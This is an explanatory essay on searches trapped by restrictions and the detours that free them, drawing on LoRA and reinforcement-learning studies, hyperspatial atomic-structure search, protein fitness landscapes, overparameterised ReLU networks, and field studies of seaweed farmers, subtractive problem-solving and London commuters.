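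In a longer experiment, Lou and colleagues trained a smaller model on a sentiment task for four passes through the data. Ordinary LoRA scored 93.52% with r = 2, 94.61% with r = 4 and 94.54% with r = 8, while full fine-tuning scored 94.90%. Raising the rank from 2 to 4 improved the score by more than the variation between runs would explain. The differences among r = 4, r = 8 and full fine-tuning are about as large as that variation. The restriction probably lowered the score at r = 2, but seeing this requires results at several ranks, and many comparisons report only one.

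Alderete and colleagues review earlier comparisons, which give a mixed picture:

- On more than 100 tasks with a small language model, LoRA averaged 1.96 points below full fine-tuning.
- On code and mathematics, a 7-billion-weight model did worse with ranks of 16 and 64 than with full fine-tuning. A rank of 256 closed the gap when the model learned from instructions and answers, but not when it continued its general training on raw text.
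- Another 7-billion-weight model fell short when LoRA covered only two of the matrices in each layer, and matched full fine-tuning when it covered all of them.

Reports of parity can also be wrong. Alderete and colleagues cite a 2022 study which found that earlier work had often used the same data to choose the best version of a model and to report its score, which inflates the score. With separate data for each step and 10 to 20 repetitions, LoRA was 0.7 to 1.9 points behind on tasks with more than 1,000 examples.

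When the 7-billion-weight model was fully fine-tuned on code and mathematics, capturing 90% of the variation in the change to W required 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical LoRA. This doesn't show that a lower-rank change must be worse, because quite different changes can perform equally well. In another study that Alderete and colleagues cite, LoRA came close to the accuracy of full fine-tuning on six tasks while altering the weights differently.

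The strongest evidence that the restriction itself causes the gap is therefore a gap that remains after a thorough search of the learning rate and starting point, and shrinks as r grows. Such a gap seems most likely when a model learns something new, such as code, from a large dataset. Ouyang and colleagues may have found one, but they fixed r at 8, and LoRA-One shows how much ordinary LoRA can gain from a better starting point alone.

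### Answers that the model already gives

In reinforcement learning, the search can be restricted even when every weight is free to change. For example, a language model generates several answers to a mathematics problem, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely. The search is restricted because training can reinforce an answer only if the model happens to generate it.

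Suppose the probability p of a correct answer depends on a single weight x, through p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The slope of p is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is one-half and about one-millionth when p is one-millionth. Training also has to estimate this slope from samples. If the model makes 16 attempts when p is one-millionth, the chance of at least one success is 0.0016%. Common methods compare each attempt with the average for the same problem, so the model learns nothing from a problem when all 16 attempts fail.

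The correct answer is still reachable in principle, and the slope towards it is positive, but the search will almost never detect that slope. In practice, the search is therefore restricted to answers the model already gives with reasonable probability. However, all problems share the same weights, so training on easier problems may raise the probability of solving a hard one until correct answers start to appear.

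In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues tested how much more trained models can solve than the *base model*, the model before reinforcement learning. They gave every model k attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if at least one attempt succeeded.

A made-up example with two problems shows why k matters. Suppose a base model solves the first problem in 30% of attempts and the second in 2%. Reinforcement learning raises the first figure to 90% and lowers the second to 0. With one attempt per problem, the average success rate rises from 16% to 45%. With 256 attempts, the base model almost always solves both problems, while the trained model solves only the first.

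Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, grew. The base models already gave a reasonable probability to the solutions that the trained models wrote. Six reinforcement learning methods gave similar results. In contrast, training a model on solutions written by a stronger model did extend the range of problems that the trained model could solve. This kind of training doesn't require the model to produce a good answer first, because the stronger model provides one.

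A model with hundreds of attempts may sometimes reach the right number by bad reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read some of the solutions to hard mathematics problems and found valid reasoning among them. Lucky guesses are much less likely in programming, where a solution has to pass a set of tests.

A second objection is that training usually maximises the success rate of a single attempt, and the trained models were better by that measure, so their poorer results at high k don't mean that they failed at what they were trained to do. But those results suggest that better policies existed even for a single attempt, since the base model sometimes solved problems that the trained model no longer solved, and training could have made those solutions more common.

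Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *ProRL*. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps, far longer than was usual, on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. A penalty kept the model close to a reference copy, which they replaced from time to time with the latest version so that the model could keep changing. On many tasks the trained model beat its starting point even when both were allowed many attempts per problem (high k), and it solved some puzzles that the starting model had failed at every attempt.

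The two sets of results conflict less than their titles suggest. Liu and colleagues saw the largest gains on tasks where the starting model was weak, such as unfamiliar logic puzzles. On some mathematics tests where it was already strong, performance with many attempts stopped improving or fell, as Yue and colleagues had found. Liu and colleagues also began with a model that had already learned from the solutions of a much larger one, whereas Yue and colleagues mostly began with models that had no such training. A longer run on more varied problems also allows more time for practice on easy problems to make hard ones solvable. Both studies date from the first half of 2025, and neither shows what happens in much larger models.

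Part of the dispute is about what counts as beyond the base model. If a model fails 256 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence, so sampling can't prove that a solution was beyond the model. Yet a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has little use unless someone can check all the answers. Training that raised the rate to 90% would change what people could do with the model, even if the base model could already have produced every solution.

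## Experiments on detours through extra dimensions

When Ouyang and colleagues let the whole weight matrix change, training left the low-rank set and did not return. A search at what *Subspace optima* calls a local subspace optimum can instead take a detour outside its restricted set and return to a better point in it.

### A ring around the dip

Take the objective

f(x, y) = −(x² + y² − 1)² + 0.1x

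and search along the line y = 0. There is a peak of about −0.10 at x = −0.99 and one of about +0.10 at x = 1.01. Between them, the objective falls to about −1.00. A searcher who starts at the lower peak and keeps to the line has to lose 0.90 before gaining anything.

In the plane, the first term is zero everywhere on the circle of radius 1, so the circle forms a ridge of height 0.1x. The objective rises all the way from the lower peak to the higher one if the searcher raises y to 0.16 to reach the circle, follows it round to (1, 0), and then moves along the line.

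If x stays at the lower peak, raising y changes the objective by about 0.05y² − y⁴, so this peak of the line is a saddle point of the plane. The slope in y is zero there by symmetry, so a search that follows the gradient exactly will never leave the line, but any small nudge in y is enough to make it climb away. Tuning y alone gains less than 0.001, whereas the whole detour gains 0.20.

The searcher returns to the line on its own because the highest point of the ring happens to lie on it. If we add 0.1y to the objective, the highest point moves to about (0.72, 0.72), and the searcher has to be pushed back to the line, for example by subtracting a penalty of ½μy² and gradually increasing μ.

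The result depends on when the penalty is applied. In the original example, a penalty with μ above about 0.1 makes the lower peak a true peak again, so a searcher who has barely left it slides back. With μ = 0.2, the searcher on the ring slides back unless x has already passed about −0.5. Once x is positive, no penalty of this kind can send the searcher back to the lower peak.

### Atoms in a fourth dimension

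*Hyperspatial optimisation of structures* (Pickard, 2019) uses the same idea to predict how atoms arrange themselves. The objective is minus the energy. A simple search places the atoms at random, lets them move downhill in energy until they stop, and repeats this many times. Most attempts end in a poor arrangement because the atoms block each other.

In Pickard's smallest example, two atoms sit at −1 and 1 on a line, and a third has its best position between them. If the third atom starts outside the pair, it gets stuck because it can't pass through the nearer atom. In a plane, that sticking point is a saddle point, and the third atom can move around the nearer one.

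For larger clusters, the procedure has four steps:

1. Place the atoms at random inside a four-dimensional ball, without overlaps.
2. Compute the energy with the usual formula, but use the four-dimensional distances between atoms.
3. Move the atoms downhill in small steps, adding a penalty of ½μl² for each atom, where l is its distance from ordinary space.
4. Multiply μ by 1.001 after every step, which doubles it about every 700 steps, until all the atoms are back in ordinary space.

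Atoms that fit well together return quickly from the fourth dimension, while those that press against their neighbours stay there longer and can still move past each other.

Pickard tested this on clusters of identical atoms, using the Lennard-Jones potential, a standard formula for their attraction and repulsion. Researchers are highly confident that they know the best arrangements of these clusters, so successes can be counted. The table gives the approximate number of attempts per success. The atoms fill 5% of the ball in a loose start and 20% in a dense start.

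| Atoms | Loose start, 3D | Loose start, 4D | Dense start, 3D | Dense start, 4D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 37 | 32,000 | 2,000 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| 38 | 1,000,000 | 2,500 | 7,900 | 1,600 |
| 39 | 25,000 | 1,300 | 1,300 | 1,600 |
| 47 | 40,000 | 4,000 | 3,200 | 4,000 |
| 55 | 400,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 1,600 |
| 69 | 10,000,000 | 790,000 | 790,000 | 790,000 |

Pickard's abstract gives a typical speed-up of about 100 times. The speed-up ranges from 10 to 400 times when the atoms start loosely packed. When they start densely packed, it is about 5 times for 38 atoms and 2.5 times for 55 atoms, with no gain for the other sizes. Packing the atoms more tightly in three dimensions therefore provides much of the benefit of adding a fourth. Pickard also points out that filling the same fraction of the ball makes for a tighter start in more dimensions, so the comparison isn't quite even.

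Still, the four-dimensional search barely depends on how densely the atoms are packed, which helps when the right density is unknown. When the atoms filled just over half of the ball, the three-dimensional search always found the best arrangement of 38 atoms but never found the best arrangement of 37.

The gains were much larger when atoms had to change places. In one test, 12 atoms of one kind and 13 of another lie on a line, and the best arrangement alternates the two kinds. Atoms on a line can't pass each other, so the search succeeds only if the random start already has the right order, which happens about once in 5 million attempts. With two extra dimensions, it succeeded about once in 16. In another test, 207 carbon atoms with fixed bonds had to unfold into a flat sheet, and one extra dimension made success sixty times as likely. In four dimensions, any knot in a string can come undone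 without the string being cut.

As on the ring, squeezing more slowly helped. When Pickard started with a somewhat larger μ but let it grow about ten times more slowly, the success rate for 38 atoms rose from about 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 630. Two established methods that don't use extra dimensions had succeeded about 1 time in 1,300.

Pickard's search starts outside ordinary space, so strictly speaking it avoids traps rather than rescuing an arrangement that is already stuck. Older proposals come closer to van Merwijk's idea. They first let the atoms settle in three dimensions, then let them move through a higher-dimensional space at constant energy, and finally returned them to three, according to *Improving structure search with hyperspatial optimization and TETRIS seeding* (Gochitashvili, Meyers and colleagues, 2025).

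### Does the fourth dimension pay for itself?

Gochitashvili and colleagues also ran their own tests, starting with an ordinary three-dimensional arrangement and giving each atom a small random shift into the fourth dimension. For Lennard-Jones clusters, this roughly doubled the success rate. But each attempt took about 1.9 times as many steps, and each step took 8% longer, so an attempt needed about 2.1 times as much computing time. This cancels nearly all of the gain, although the researchers judge that some benefit remains. Choosing the better of two ways to place the atoms at the start made a 2.3-fold difference, slightly more than the fourth dimension did.

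They then used more realistic energies, computed with neural networks trained on quantum-mechanical calculations. For gold clusters, the fourth dimension lowered the average energy of the best 2,000 arrangements out of 5,000, but each attempt took 1.78 times as long. To allow for the extra time, they compared this average with that of only the best 1,124 or so arrangements from the three-dimensional search, and most of the advantage disappeared.

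Mixed clusters of copper, palladium and silver benefited more. When the elements started in random order, searches with small shifts into the fourth dimension cut the average gap to the best known energy by about 10% but took 2.24 times as long. Searches with larger shifts cut it by about 30% and took 3.25 times as long. Starting with the atoms grouped by element greatly improved the results, even in three dimensions. The extra dimension seems mainly to help atoms swap places, which is less necessary when someone already knows which element belongs in the core and can place it there at the start.

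For crystals, adding a fourth dimension did not systematically improve the search. For one tin alloy, only the four-dimensional search found the best known structure, and for another, only the three-dimensional search did.

The extra dimensions can also be non-spatial. *Machine-learning enabled optimization of atomic structures using atoms with fractional existence* (2022) adds spare atoms to a cluster and gives each atom a variable for how fully it exists. An atom can then fade out in one place while another appears elsewhere, so no atom has to move through the cluster. This sped up the search for large and difficult copper clusters.

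A similar problem arises in locating sensors from the distances between some of them. In a plane, a sensor on the wrong side of its neighbours may be blocked by them, but in three dimensions it can pass over them. According to *Sensor network localization has a benign landscape after low-dimensional relaxation* (2025), ordinary local search often gets trapped when few distances are known, even if those distances determine the positions. Adding a few dimensions often works in practice, even where standard theory gives no guarantee, and the paper proves results that partly explain why.

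### Indirect paths in a protein

In the atom experiments, researchers invented the extra dimensions, but a protein already has many available. A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 kinds, and it evolves mostly by changing one amino acid at a time.

In *Adaptation in protein fitness landscapes is facilitated by indirect paths*, Wu, Dai and colleagues (2016) studied four sites in GB1, a piece of a bacterial protein that binds to antibodies. With 20 possible amino acids at each site, there are 160,000 variants, and they measured about 93% of them. Their objective, which they call fitness, reflects how well a variant folds and binds, and they estimated it by comparing how common each variant was before and after selection for binding.

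Only 2.4% of the variants were fitter than the natural protein. *How far can you go?*, a later review of such measurements, reports that the best variant was nearly nine times as fit as the natural protein, and that none of the top 15 shares an amino acid with it at any of the four sites.

On a *direct path*, every step replaces an original amino acid with the one the target has at that site. If the target differs at all four sites, the steps can be taken in 24 orders, and the paths run through a restricted set of 16 variants. Wu and colleagues found 29 such sets in which the target was the only peak. In each set, fitness rose at every step on between 1 and 12 of the 24 direct paths, so at least half were blocked.

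In other sets there is no direct path at all. This happens when two changes are each harmful alone but beneficial together, as with the ridge of the function h. Suppose the two sites hold a and b, and the protein would be fitter with A and B. Wu and colleagues describe two ways round:

- In a *conversion*, one site passes through a third amino acid, c. The protein goes from ab to cb, then to cB, and finally to AB.
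- In a *detour*, another site changes first. This makes the changes to A and B beneficial one at a time, and afterwards the other site changes back.

Both routes leave the restricted set and return to it, so ab is a local subspace optimum if every step is an improvement. Wu and colleagues examined about 20,000 blocked pairs and found that more than 40% had at least one working conversion and fewer than 20% had a working detour. On average, though, only 1.2 of the 36 possible conversions for each pair worked, and only 0.27 of the 38 possible detours.

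They then filled in the missing variants with a statistical model. The complete landscape had 30 peaks, 15 of them fitter than the natural protein. Using direct paths alone, 34% of all variants could climb to all 15 of those peaks, and 93% could when indirect paths were also allowed.

Evolution may not take an uphill path even when one exists. In simulations where each step was the most beneficial change available, conversions made up 17% of the steps and detours only 0.1%. When every beneficial change was equally likely, conversions made up 59% and detours 3.7%.

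*Novelty Search Promotes Antigenic Diversity in Microbial Pathogens* simulated evolution on the same landscape. A search that favoured only fitter variants found the highest peak in a few trials, probably because it happened to start nearby. A search that also rewarded variants for differing from earlier ones found it in fewer than 25 generations on average. The paper reports one peak for every 25 variants, or 6,400 peaks instead of 30, so it must define a peak differently. Its other figures for the landscape may not be comparable either.

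Wu and colleagues chose these four sites because they interact unusually strongly. They contain 12 of the 20 strongest positive interactions between pairs of sites in the protein. This makes blocked pairs more common than at typical sites and may also affect how many detours work. The number of possible detours grows with the length of the chain, from 38 for four sites to 1,026 for all 56 sites of GB1, but nobody knows what share of the additional detours would work. In nature, a single change to the DNA can produce only about six of the 19 alternatives at each site. When Wu and colleagues repeated their analysis with this limit, they found fewer reachable variants, but indirect paths still helped substantially.

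### Adding neurons to a stuck network

Another way to free a stuck search is to add variables and keep them. In *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Safran and Shamir (2017) trained small networks to imitate a target network of the same type. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs, then outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, and the network adds up these outputs. A network with at least as many units as the target can copy it perfectly, so any run that stops with an error clearly above zero has got stuck.

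They ran the training 1,000 times for each combination of sizes, with up to 20 units, and used exact arithmetic to confirm that the stuck runs had ended next to a true local optimum. The table gives the share of runs that got stuck.

| Units in the target | No extra unit | One extra unit | Two extra units |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.1% | none found |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% | none found |
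| 13 | 73.0% | 1.5% | none found |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% | none found |
| 18 | 90.0% | 36.9% | none found |

One extra unit almost solves the problem for small targets but not for larger ones. With 19 units in the target, 49.1% of runs still got stuck. If two extra units follow the same pattern, they may start to fail on targets larger than those Safran and Shamir tested.

Fukumizu and Amari (1999), in *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons*, explain how an extra unit can help a stuck network. They replace one hidden unit, whose output has weight v, with two copies whose outputs have weights λv and (1 − λ)v. These weights add up to v, so the network computes the same function for any λ, and the stuck point becomes a line of points in the larger space. The gradient is still zero everywhere on this line.

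The copies can now move apart. Shift the input weights of the first copy by (1 − λ)δ and those of the second by −λδ, where δ is a small change. The first-order effects cancel, and the objective changes by about

−½ λ(1 − λ) Q(δ),

where Q(δ) depends on the errors that the stuck network still makes. There are two main cases:

- If Q is positive for some changes and negative for others, every point on the line is a saddle point.
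- If Q is positive for every change, moving the copies apart lowers the objective when λ is between 0 and 1, and the larger network is stuck too. With λ = 1.5, so that the copies have weights 1.5v and −0.5v, moving them apart raises it.

(If Q is always negative, the two ranges of λ in the second case are swapped.) Two networks that compute the same function can therefore differ in whether a small change will improve them.

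Fukumizu and Amari's proof assumes units with a smooth response, but Safran and Shamir's units have a kink at zero. For networks like Safran and Shamir's, *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape* (Safran, Yehudai and Shamir, 2020) proves that adding one unit turns a non-global optimum of the smaller network into a saddle point.

The runs with an extra unit could still get stuck, as 49.1% did, because the larger network has new traps of its own, which the proof does not cover. *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022) shows how this works for traps with particular symmetries. In one family, the traps first appear at size 6. With one extra unit, they first appear at size 8, which is also the smallest target size at which Safran and Shamir saw such a network get stuck. Two extra units remove the whole family and create no new traps.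 For another family, one extra unit is enough.

The search enlarges the restricted set and doesn't return to it, so this is not a detour in van Merwijk's sense. The trained network keeps its extra units. In Safran and Shamir's setting someone could remove them afterwards, because in a perfect copy each surplus unit is either zero or points in the same direction as another unit and can be merged with it. But a network trained on real data rarely fits perfectly, and removing a unit would then usually change what the network computes.

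### New dimensions can bring new traps

Adding a dimension can turn a peak of the restricted set into a saddle point, but it can't turn any other point of that set into a peak. It can also create peaks outside the set. For example, suppose we extend an objective f(x) on the line y = 0 to f(x) + cos(10y) on the plane. Every peak on the line remains a peak, and a row of copies appears on either side of it, so the search has more places to get stuck and no new way to escape the old ones.

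So an extra dimension has to interact with the old variables in a helpful way, as the researchers arranged in the atom experiments. Pickard notes that the energy can be extended to four dimensions in more than one way. Using the same formula with four-dimensional distances works because it keeps the atoms' attraction and repulsion while giving them room to move past each other. More room doesn't always help, though, because when the atoms filled 10% of the ball, adding a second extra dimension lowered the success rate for 38 atoms from about 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 6,300.

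Pickard also cites the *no-free-lunch theorem*, which implies that no search method beats another on average over all possible objectives. If a detour through a fourth dimension does well on clusters, it must do worse on some other objectives. The tests favoured the method in some respects, because Pickard deliberately chose systems that are hard for random search and designed the line of alternating atoms to be extremely hard.

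Tests like these can show that useful detours exist and that a simple search can find them. They can also measure the success rate exactly, because the best arrangement is known. They can't show how often a stuck search on a new problem has a useful detour nearby, just as the share of blocked pairs at four strongly interacting sites isn't an estimate for proteins in general.

For a new problem, a search through extra dimensions should be compared with an ordinary search given the same computing time, because an ordinary search can also escape a trap by restarting from another random point. If an attempt in four dimensions takes twice as long, it has to succeed more than twice as often to be worthwhile. Extra dimensions are easily worthwhile for Pickard's line of alternating atoms and roughly break even for the gold clusters.

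## Studies of people who overlook a variable

Unlike Pickard, who knew which dimension to add to the search for atomic structures, someone who has overlooked a variable doesn't know what to add. To an observer, they look much like someone who knows about the variable and has good reason not to change it. Researchers have tried to tell these cases apart on seaweed farms, in psychology laboratories and on the London Underground.

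### The size of a seaweed pod

Farmers in Nusa Penida, Indonesia, grow seaweed on lines stretched between stakes in shallow water. They cut pieces called pods from the last harvest, tie them to the lines and harvest about five weeks later. Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein surveyed 489 of these farmers for *Learning Through Noticing* (2014). The farmers had grown seaweed for 18 years on average, enough time for up to 180 crops at 37 days each.

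Nearly all the farmers could state the distance between their lines and the best distance between pods. But 86% couldn't state the size of their pods, and 87% wouldn't guess the best size. The pods averaged 106 grams, and a single farmer's pods typically varied by about 39 grams.

Hanna and colleagues then ran two trials on the plots of 117 farmers. In one, 65 farmers cut pods as usual, and the researchers sorted the pods into small, medium and large and planted each group on separate lines. In the other, 52 farmers grew pods of set weights, covering a wider range, at two spacings.

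| Change in pod size | Predicted gain in income (median) |
| --- | --- |
| from the farmer's average to the best of the usual sizes | 7% |
| from the worst to the best of the usual sizes | 23% |
| from the farmer's average to the best of the wider range | 38% |

The farmers did better with spacing, which they did keep track of. For 80% of them, the better of the two distances was 15 cm, about what they already used.

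The gains are predictions from a single crop, and they assume that prices and other methods stay the same. They are probably too high, because the size that does best in one crop does so partly by luck. In the first trial, each size also grew on only three or four lines, so a pod size could have done well because it was on a good patch of seabed. The second trial avoided this problem by scattering the sizes at random.

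### When the farmers changed

The farmers helped to plant, weigh and harvest the trial pods, so they had access to all the data. When the researchers returned after the trials, they found no detectable change in the farmers' pod sizes compared with a control group. They then gave each farmer a table of the results by pod size, pointed out the best size, and came back about two months later.

This time, the share of farmers who reported changing a technique had risen by about 16 percentage points relative to the control group. Their pods had also become heavier, with the estimated average rising from about 93 to 100 grams between the two visits while the control group's fell from 98 to 95.

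The evidence is weaker than this summary suggests. The effect on pod size after the tables, about 7 grams, is significant only at the 10% level, and not even at that level in a stricter analysis. The difference between the two visits is more strongly significant (p = 0.003), but the difference in self-reported changes is not significant (p = 0.15). But an average understates the response if some farmers moved to larger pods and others to smaller ones, as the tables advised.

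The farmers may simply have followed advice, since someone sat down with them and named the best size. But only about 10% had said beforehand that they would change their methods on the advice of a government or charity, while about 40% had said they would do so because of results from other plots. They also knew the tables were coming, so some may have waited for them. Hanna and colleagues reply that the delay still gave farmers a reason to study the raw results. Nobody measured later harvests, so we don't know whether the new sizes raised anyone's income.

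### Why long experience didn't help

In the model that Hanna and colleagues propose, a farmer starts with a belief about how likely each input is to matter, and keeping track of an input takes effort. Suppose tracking pod size takes effort worth 5 per season, and choosing the right size would gain 100 per season if size matters. A farmer who thinks there is a 1% chance that size matters expects to gain only 1 from tracking it, and so ignores it. If size does matter, the farmer misses a net gain of 95 every season. The farmer can't discover the mistake from the harvests without knowing which pod sizes went into each one.

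The loss can be arbitrarily large if the farmer's initial belief is low enough. Many other models of limited attention assume that people already know which inputs are worth attending to, so they never lose more by ignoring an input than the effort they save.

In this model, a neglected input varies at random, whereas y stayed at 0 in the worked example. Suppose instead that y is 0 or 3 with equal probability, and the searcher tunes only x. The best x is then 2.25, with an average value of 6.625, well short of 10. But the result at x = 2.25 is 4.375 when y is 0 and 8.875 when y is 3. Sorting the results by y would reveal this difference without new trials.

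The farmers were in a similar position. Their restricted set contained only methods that left pod size to chance, so size varied from one pod to the next. This gave them data on the small changes in size that a search normally has to make on purpose. That would explain why the trials, which only added more data, had so little effect.

In the model, each input also has a separate effect, so ignoring one doesn't distort the effects of the others. This may be too simple, because if larger pods need more room, 15 cm may be the best spacing only for the pods the farmers usually cut.

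Hanna and colleagues consider several other explanations:

- Cutting pods to a set size might not be worth the labour, but then the farmers would have had no reason to respond to the tables.
- The farmers might have struggled with the arithmetic, but they had managed to get spacing about right.
- The differences in size might have been too small to notice, but people can detect a difference in weight of about 2%, and the pods varied by about a third.

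The farmers seem to have known that pods vary in size but thought that size didn't matter. Spacing is still visible at harvest, while a pod's original size is not, and farmers used to other crops may have learned that spacing matters more than seed size. Experience can mislead in this way elsewhere too. Hanna and colleagues retell a case from northern India, where farmers who had replaced their bullocks with tractors put blankets over the engines in cold weather and neglected the oil filters.

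### Overlooking the option to remove something

Gabrielle Adams, Benjamin Converse, Andrew Hales and Leidy Klotz studied a different kind of omission in *People systematically overlook subtractive changes* (2021). According to Nature Asia, 1,153 people took part in their experiments, which included a geometrical puzzle, a Lego structure and a miniature golf course. People might add too often because they consider removing something and reject the idea, or because they never think of removing anything. The Week explained in *Why people systematically discard subtractive solutions* (2021) that the researchers concentrated on the second possibility.

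In the Lego task, a roof wobbled on a single small block on top of a wide pillar, and participants had to steady it. They could add more supports, or take the block away and let the roof rest on the pillar. According to Science News Explores' *Most people will add something*, the researchers told 98 participants that each added piece would cost 10 cents, and 40 of them (41%) removed the block. Another 99 were also told that removing pieces was free, and 60 of them (61%) removed it.

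The best way to prop up the roof by only adding blocks is a subspace optimum. People who only added blocks knew that the number of blocks could change, so they didn't quite overlook a variable. They searched in only one direction from the starting point, so their search stopped at an edge, as in the earlier example restricted to x ≤ 1.

The reminder may also have helped participants who had thought of removing the block but assumed that it would cost money. Other results from the same research are better evidence of overlooking, because they involve practice and mental load, which don't change what a solution costs. Science News' *People add by default even when subtraction makes more sense* reports that three practice rounds made people more likely to remove squares in a grid puzzle where removing them was the best solution. Participants also found such solutions less often under a heavier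 mental load.

Later attempts to reproduce the bias have had mixed results. FORRT's *People systematically overlook subtractive changes*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a 2022 study by Fillon and colleagues as a success, with 1,155 additive ideas and 297 subtractive ones. The count alone doesn't show that people overlooked subtraction, since there may have been more sensible things to add than to remove. But Fillon and colleagues also found that explicit cues increased subtraction.

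In *People overlook subtractive changes differently depending on age, culture, and task*, Juvrud, Myers and Nyström (2024) found weaker evidence of a preference for adding. In a Lego task with 55 Swedish and American adults, those who only added bricks did not significantly outnumber those who only removed them. A clear majority of solutions added at least one brick, and most of these came from the Americans. In a grid task, adults showed no preference between adding and removing on neutral patterns, while children aged 9 and 10 added more than adults did.

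However, Juvrud and colleagues had told everyone that they could take bricks away and should use as few as possible. If reminders work, these instructions should have weakened the bias. With only 55 people, a test would also miss a true 60–40 preference more than half the time.

In another experiment, people played a computer game in which they opened doors either by adding blocks to a platform or by removing them. In a final room where both methods worked, players tended to use the one they had practised. Recent experience can therefore bring either option to mind, so a fixed human preference for adding is less plausible.

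The largest of these later studies is Uhler, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of solution efficiency and valence of instruction on additive and subtractive solution strategies*. Participants had to make a grid symmetrical or edit a summary of a newspaper article. Overall, they added in 57% of cases in the first study and 54% in the second, but much depended on how much work each option took:

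| Task | Share who added when both options took equal work | Share who added when removing took less work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| grid, first study | 66% | 29% |
| summary, first study | 57% | 39% |
| grid, second study | 69% | 40% |
| summary, second study | 63% | 50% |

People who add lose nothing when both options take equal work, so the middle column shows a habit rather than a mistake. In the last column, which is more relevant, most people working on the grid found the shorter solution. The 29% to 40% who didn't may have been at a subspace optimum. The summaries are harder to judge, because a longer summary that takes more work may also be better.

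Uhler and colleagues kept only about 40% of the responses in the grid experiments shown here, partly because some answers were invalid, so the exact percentages may not apply to people in general. They also tested two older language models, and both added even more often than people did, GPT-4 in 71% of cases and GPT-4o in 96%.

### Commuters during a strike

In February 2014, a strike closed many stations on the London Underground, forcing many commuters to find another way to work. *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation* (Larcom, Rauch and Willems, 2017) uses travel records to compare commuters' routes before and after the strike. About 5% kept a new route once the strike was over. They could have taken it before the strike, so they had probably been using a worse one.

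The commuters can hardly have overlooked the variable, although this looks like a subspace optimum. They knew that there was more than one way across London, and a map of the network hangs in every station. They lacked experience of how good the other routes were. The effect was stronger where the map distorts distances more, which suggests that some commuters had misjudged routes they could see. They are more like a searcher on the lower peak of g, who knows that x can change but hasn't tried a value far enough away.

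It can be reasonable not to try an alternative if the trial would lose more than it gains on average. Suppose a new route takes 10 minutes longer on the first attempt and has a 1 in 20 chance of being 2 minutes faster from then on. Someone who makes 400 trips a year would save 800 minutes over the year if the route were faster, or 40 on average, so the trial is worthwhile. Someone who makes 20 trips a year would save only 2 minutes on average and is better off keeping the old route. Larcom, Rauch and Willems argue that the time and effort of searching are unlikely to explain what they found, and that commuters normally experiment too little.

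### Telling the explanations apart

People may stay where they are because they haven't noticed an option, because they haven't tried it, or because they have good reason not to change. Each explanation predicts something different in each study:

| Explanation | Farmers | Lego builders | Commuters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| not noticed | change when someone points out the effect of pod size | remove the block after a reminder | take a route they didn't know existed |
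| not tried | change after a trial | remove the block after a free test | keep a known route after a forced trial |
| good reason | don't change even after the summary | keep adding after the reminder | return to the old route |

The seaweed study best separates the first two explanations, because the farmers received the data and the summary at different times and had already answered questions about what they knew. But lack of exploration may also have played a part. The predicted gain was 38% when the trial included unfamiliar sizes but only 7% within the usual range, so the farmers might not have found the best size even by paying careful attention to their own crops.

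The Lego task can show that a reminder helps, but not why 39 of the 99 people who received it still didn't remove the block. Travel records reveal even less about attention, because they contain the routes people took but not the ones they considered. The roughly 95% of people who didn't keep a new route may already have had the best one, or may have tried only one poor alternative.

None of these studies measures how often people overlook something important. Hanna and colleagues became interested in pod size partly because few farmers elsewhere in Indonesia had followed advice about it, and Adams and colleagues built tasks in which removing something was the better solution.

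### What it costs to look for new dimensions

Pod size is an obvious thing to check once someone has pointed it out. Before that, it was one candidate among many, including the tide, the temperature, the time of day and how tightly the farmer ties the knots. Hanna and colleagues give a formula for how easily people miss something. If each of N inputs matters with probability p, and a farmer takes any given input seriously with probability q, the chance of dismissing at least one that matters is

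1 − (1 − p + pq)ᴺ.

With p = 0.1 and q = 0.8, this is 18% for 10 inputs and 87% for 100.

The 2020 post advises looking for aspects of a task that have not been varied, and in a complicated task there is good reason to suspect that some exist. The difficulty is that there are so many to check, as johnswentworth argued about bridges and websites. A farmer who tested one of 100 inputs with each crop would need about ten years to test them all.

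In the comments on *Everyday Lessons from High-Dimensional Optimization*, johnswentworth applied the same reasoning to randomised trials. A trial can turn a hunch into near-certainty, but most of the evidence is needed earlier, to pick that hunch out of an enormous number of possibilities. Picking one candidate out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits of information, or ten yes-or-no answers. Raising its probability from 50% to 95% takes only about 4 more bits.

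The seaweed study suggests that asking people what they do is a less expensive way to begin. A survey showed that the farmers did not know their pod size before any trial took place. Hanna and colleagues propose the same approach for factories. In an earlier experiment, consultants had raised productivity in Indian textile plants by 17% without new machinery. Their advice included recording defects and clearing rubbish off the floor. If the managers had overlooked such things, they should have been unable to say how often anyone cleaned the floor.

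An answer of "I don't know" is only a clue that a variable matters, because people are also ignorant of many things that don't. If the neglected variable has been varying by itself, the next step is to record it and sort the existing results by its value. This avoids a separate trial for each variable, but it can produce false leads. Among 100 irrelevant variables, about five will appear to matter at the usual 5% significance level.

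Neither method would help the baker who always bakes for forty minutes. The baker can state the baking time exactly, and the records contain no other times to compare. To find out whether baking time matters, the baker would have to try a different time, and would need some understanding of bread to choose which constant to test.

One commenter objected that engineers often want a good enough design rather than the best one. johnswentworth replied that they still search the same way and only stop sooner. That seems right about the method, but stopping sooner also affects what advice is useful. A farmer with a comfortable income may have better things to do than test 100 inputs, even if one of them would raise that income.

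Exploring more also helps little when someone else has imposed the restriction. If an aircraft layout is required, for example, spare time doesn't improve the best permitted design. johnswentworth made an exception for the engineer committed to a cantilever bridge, who could use spare time to consider another type of bridge.

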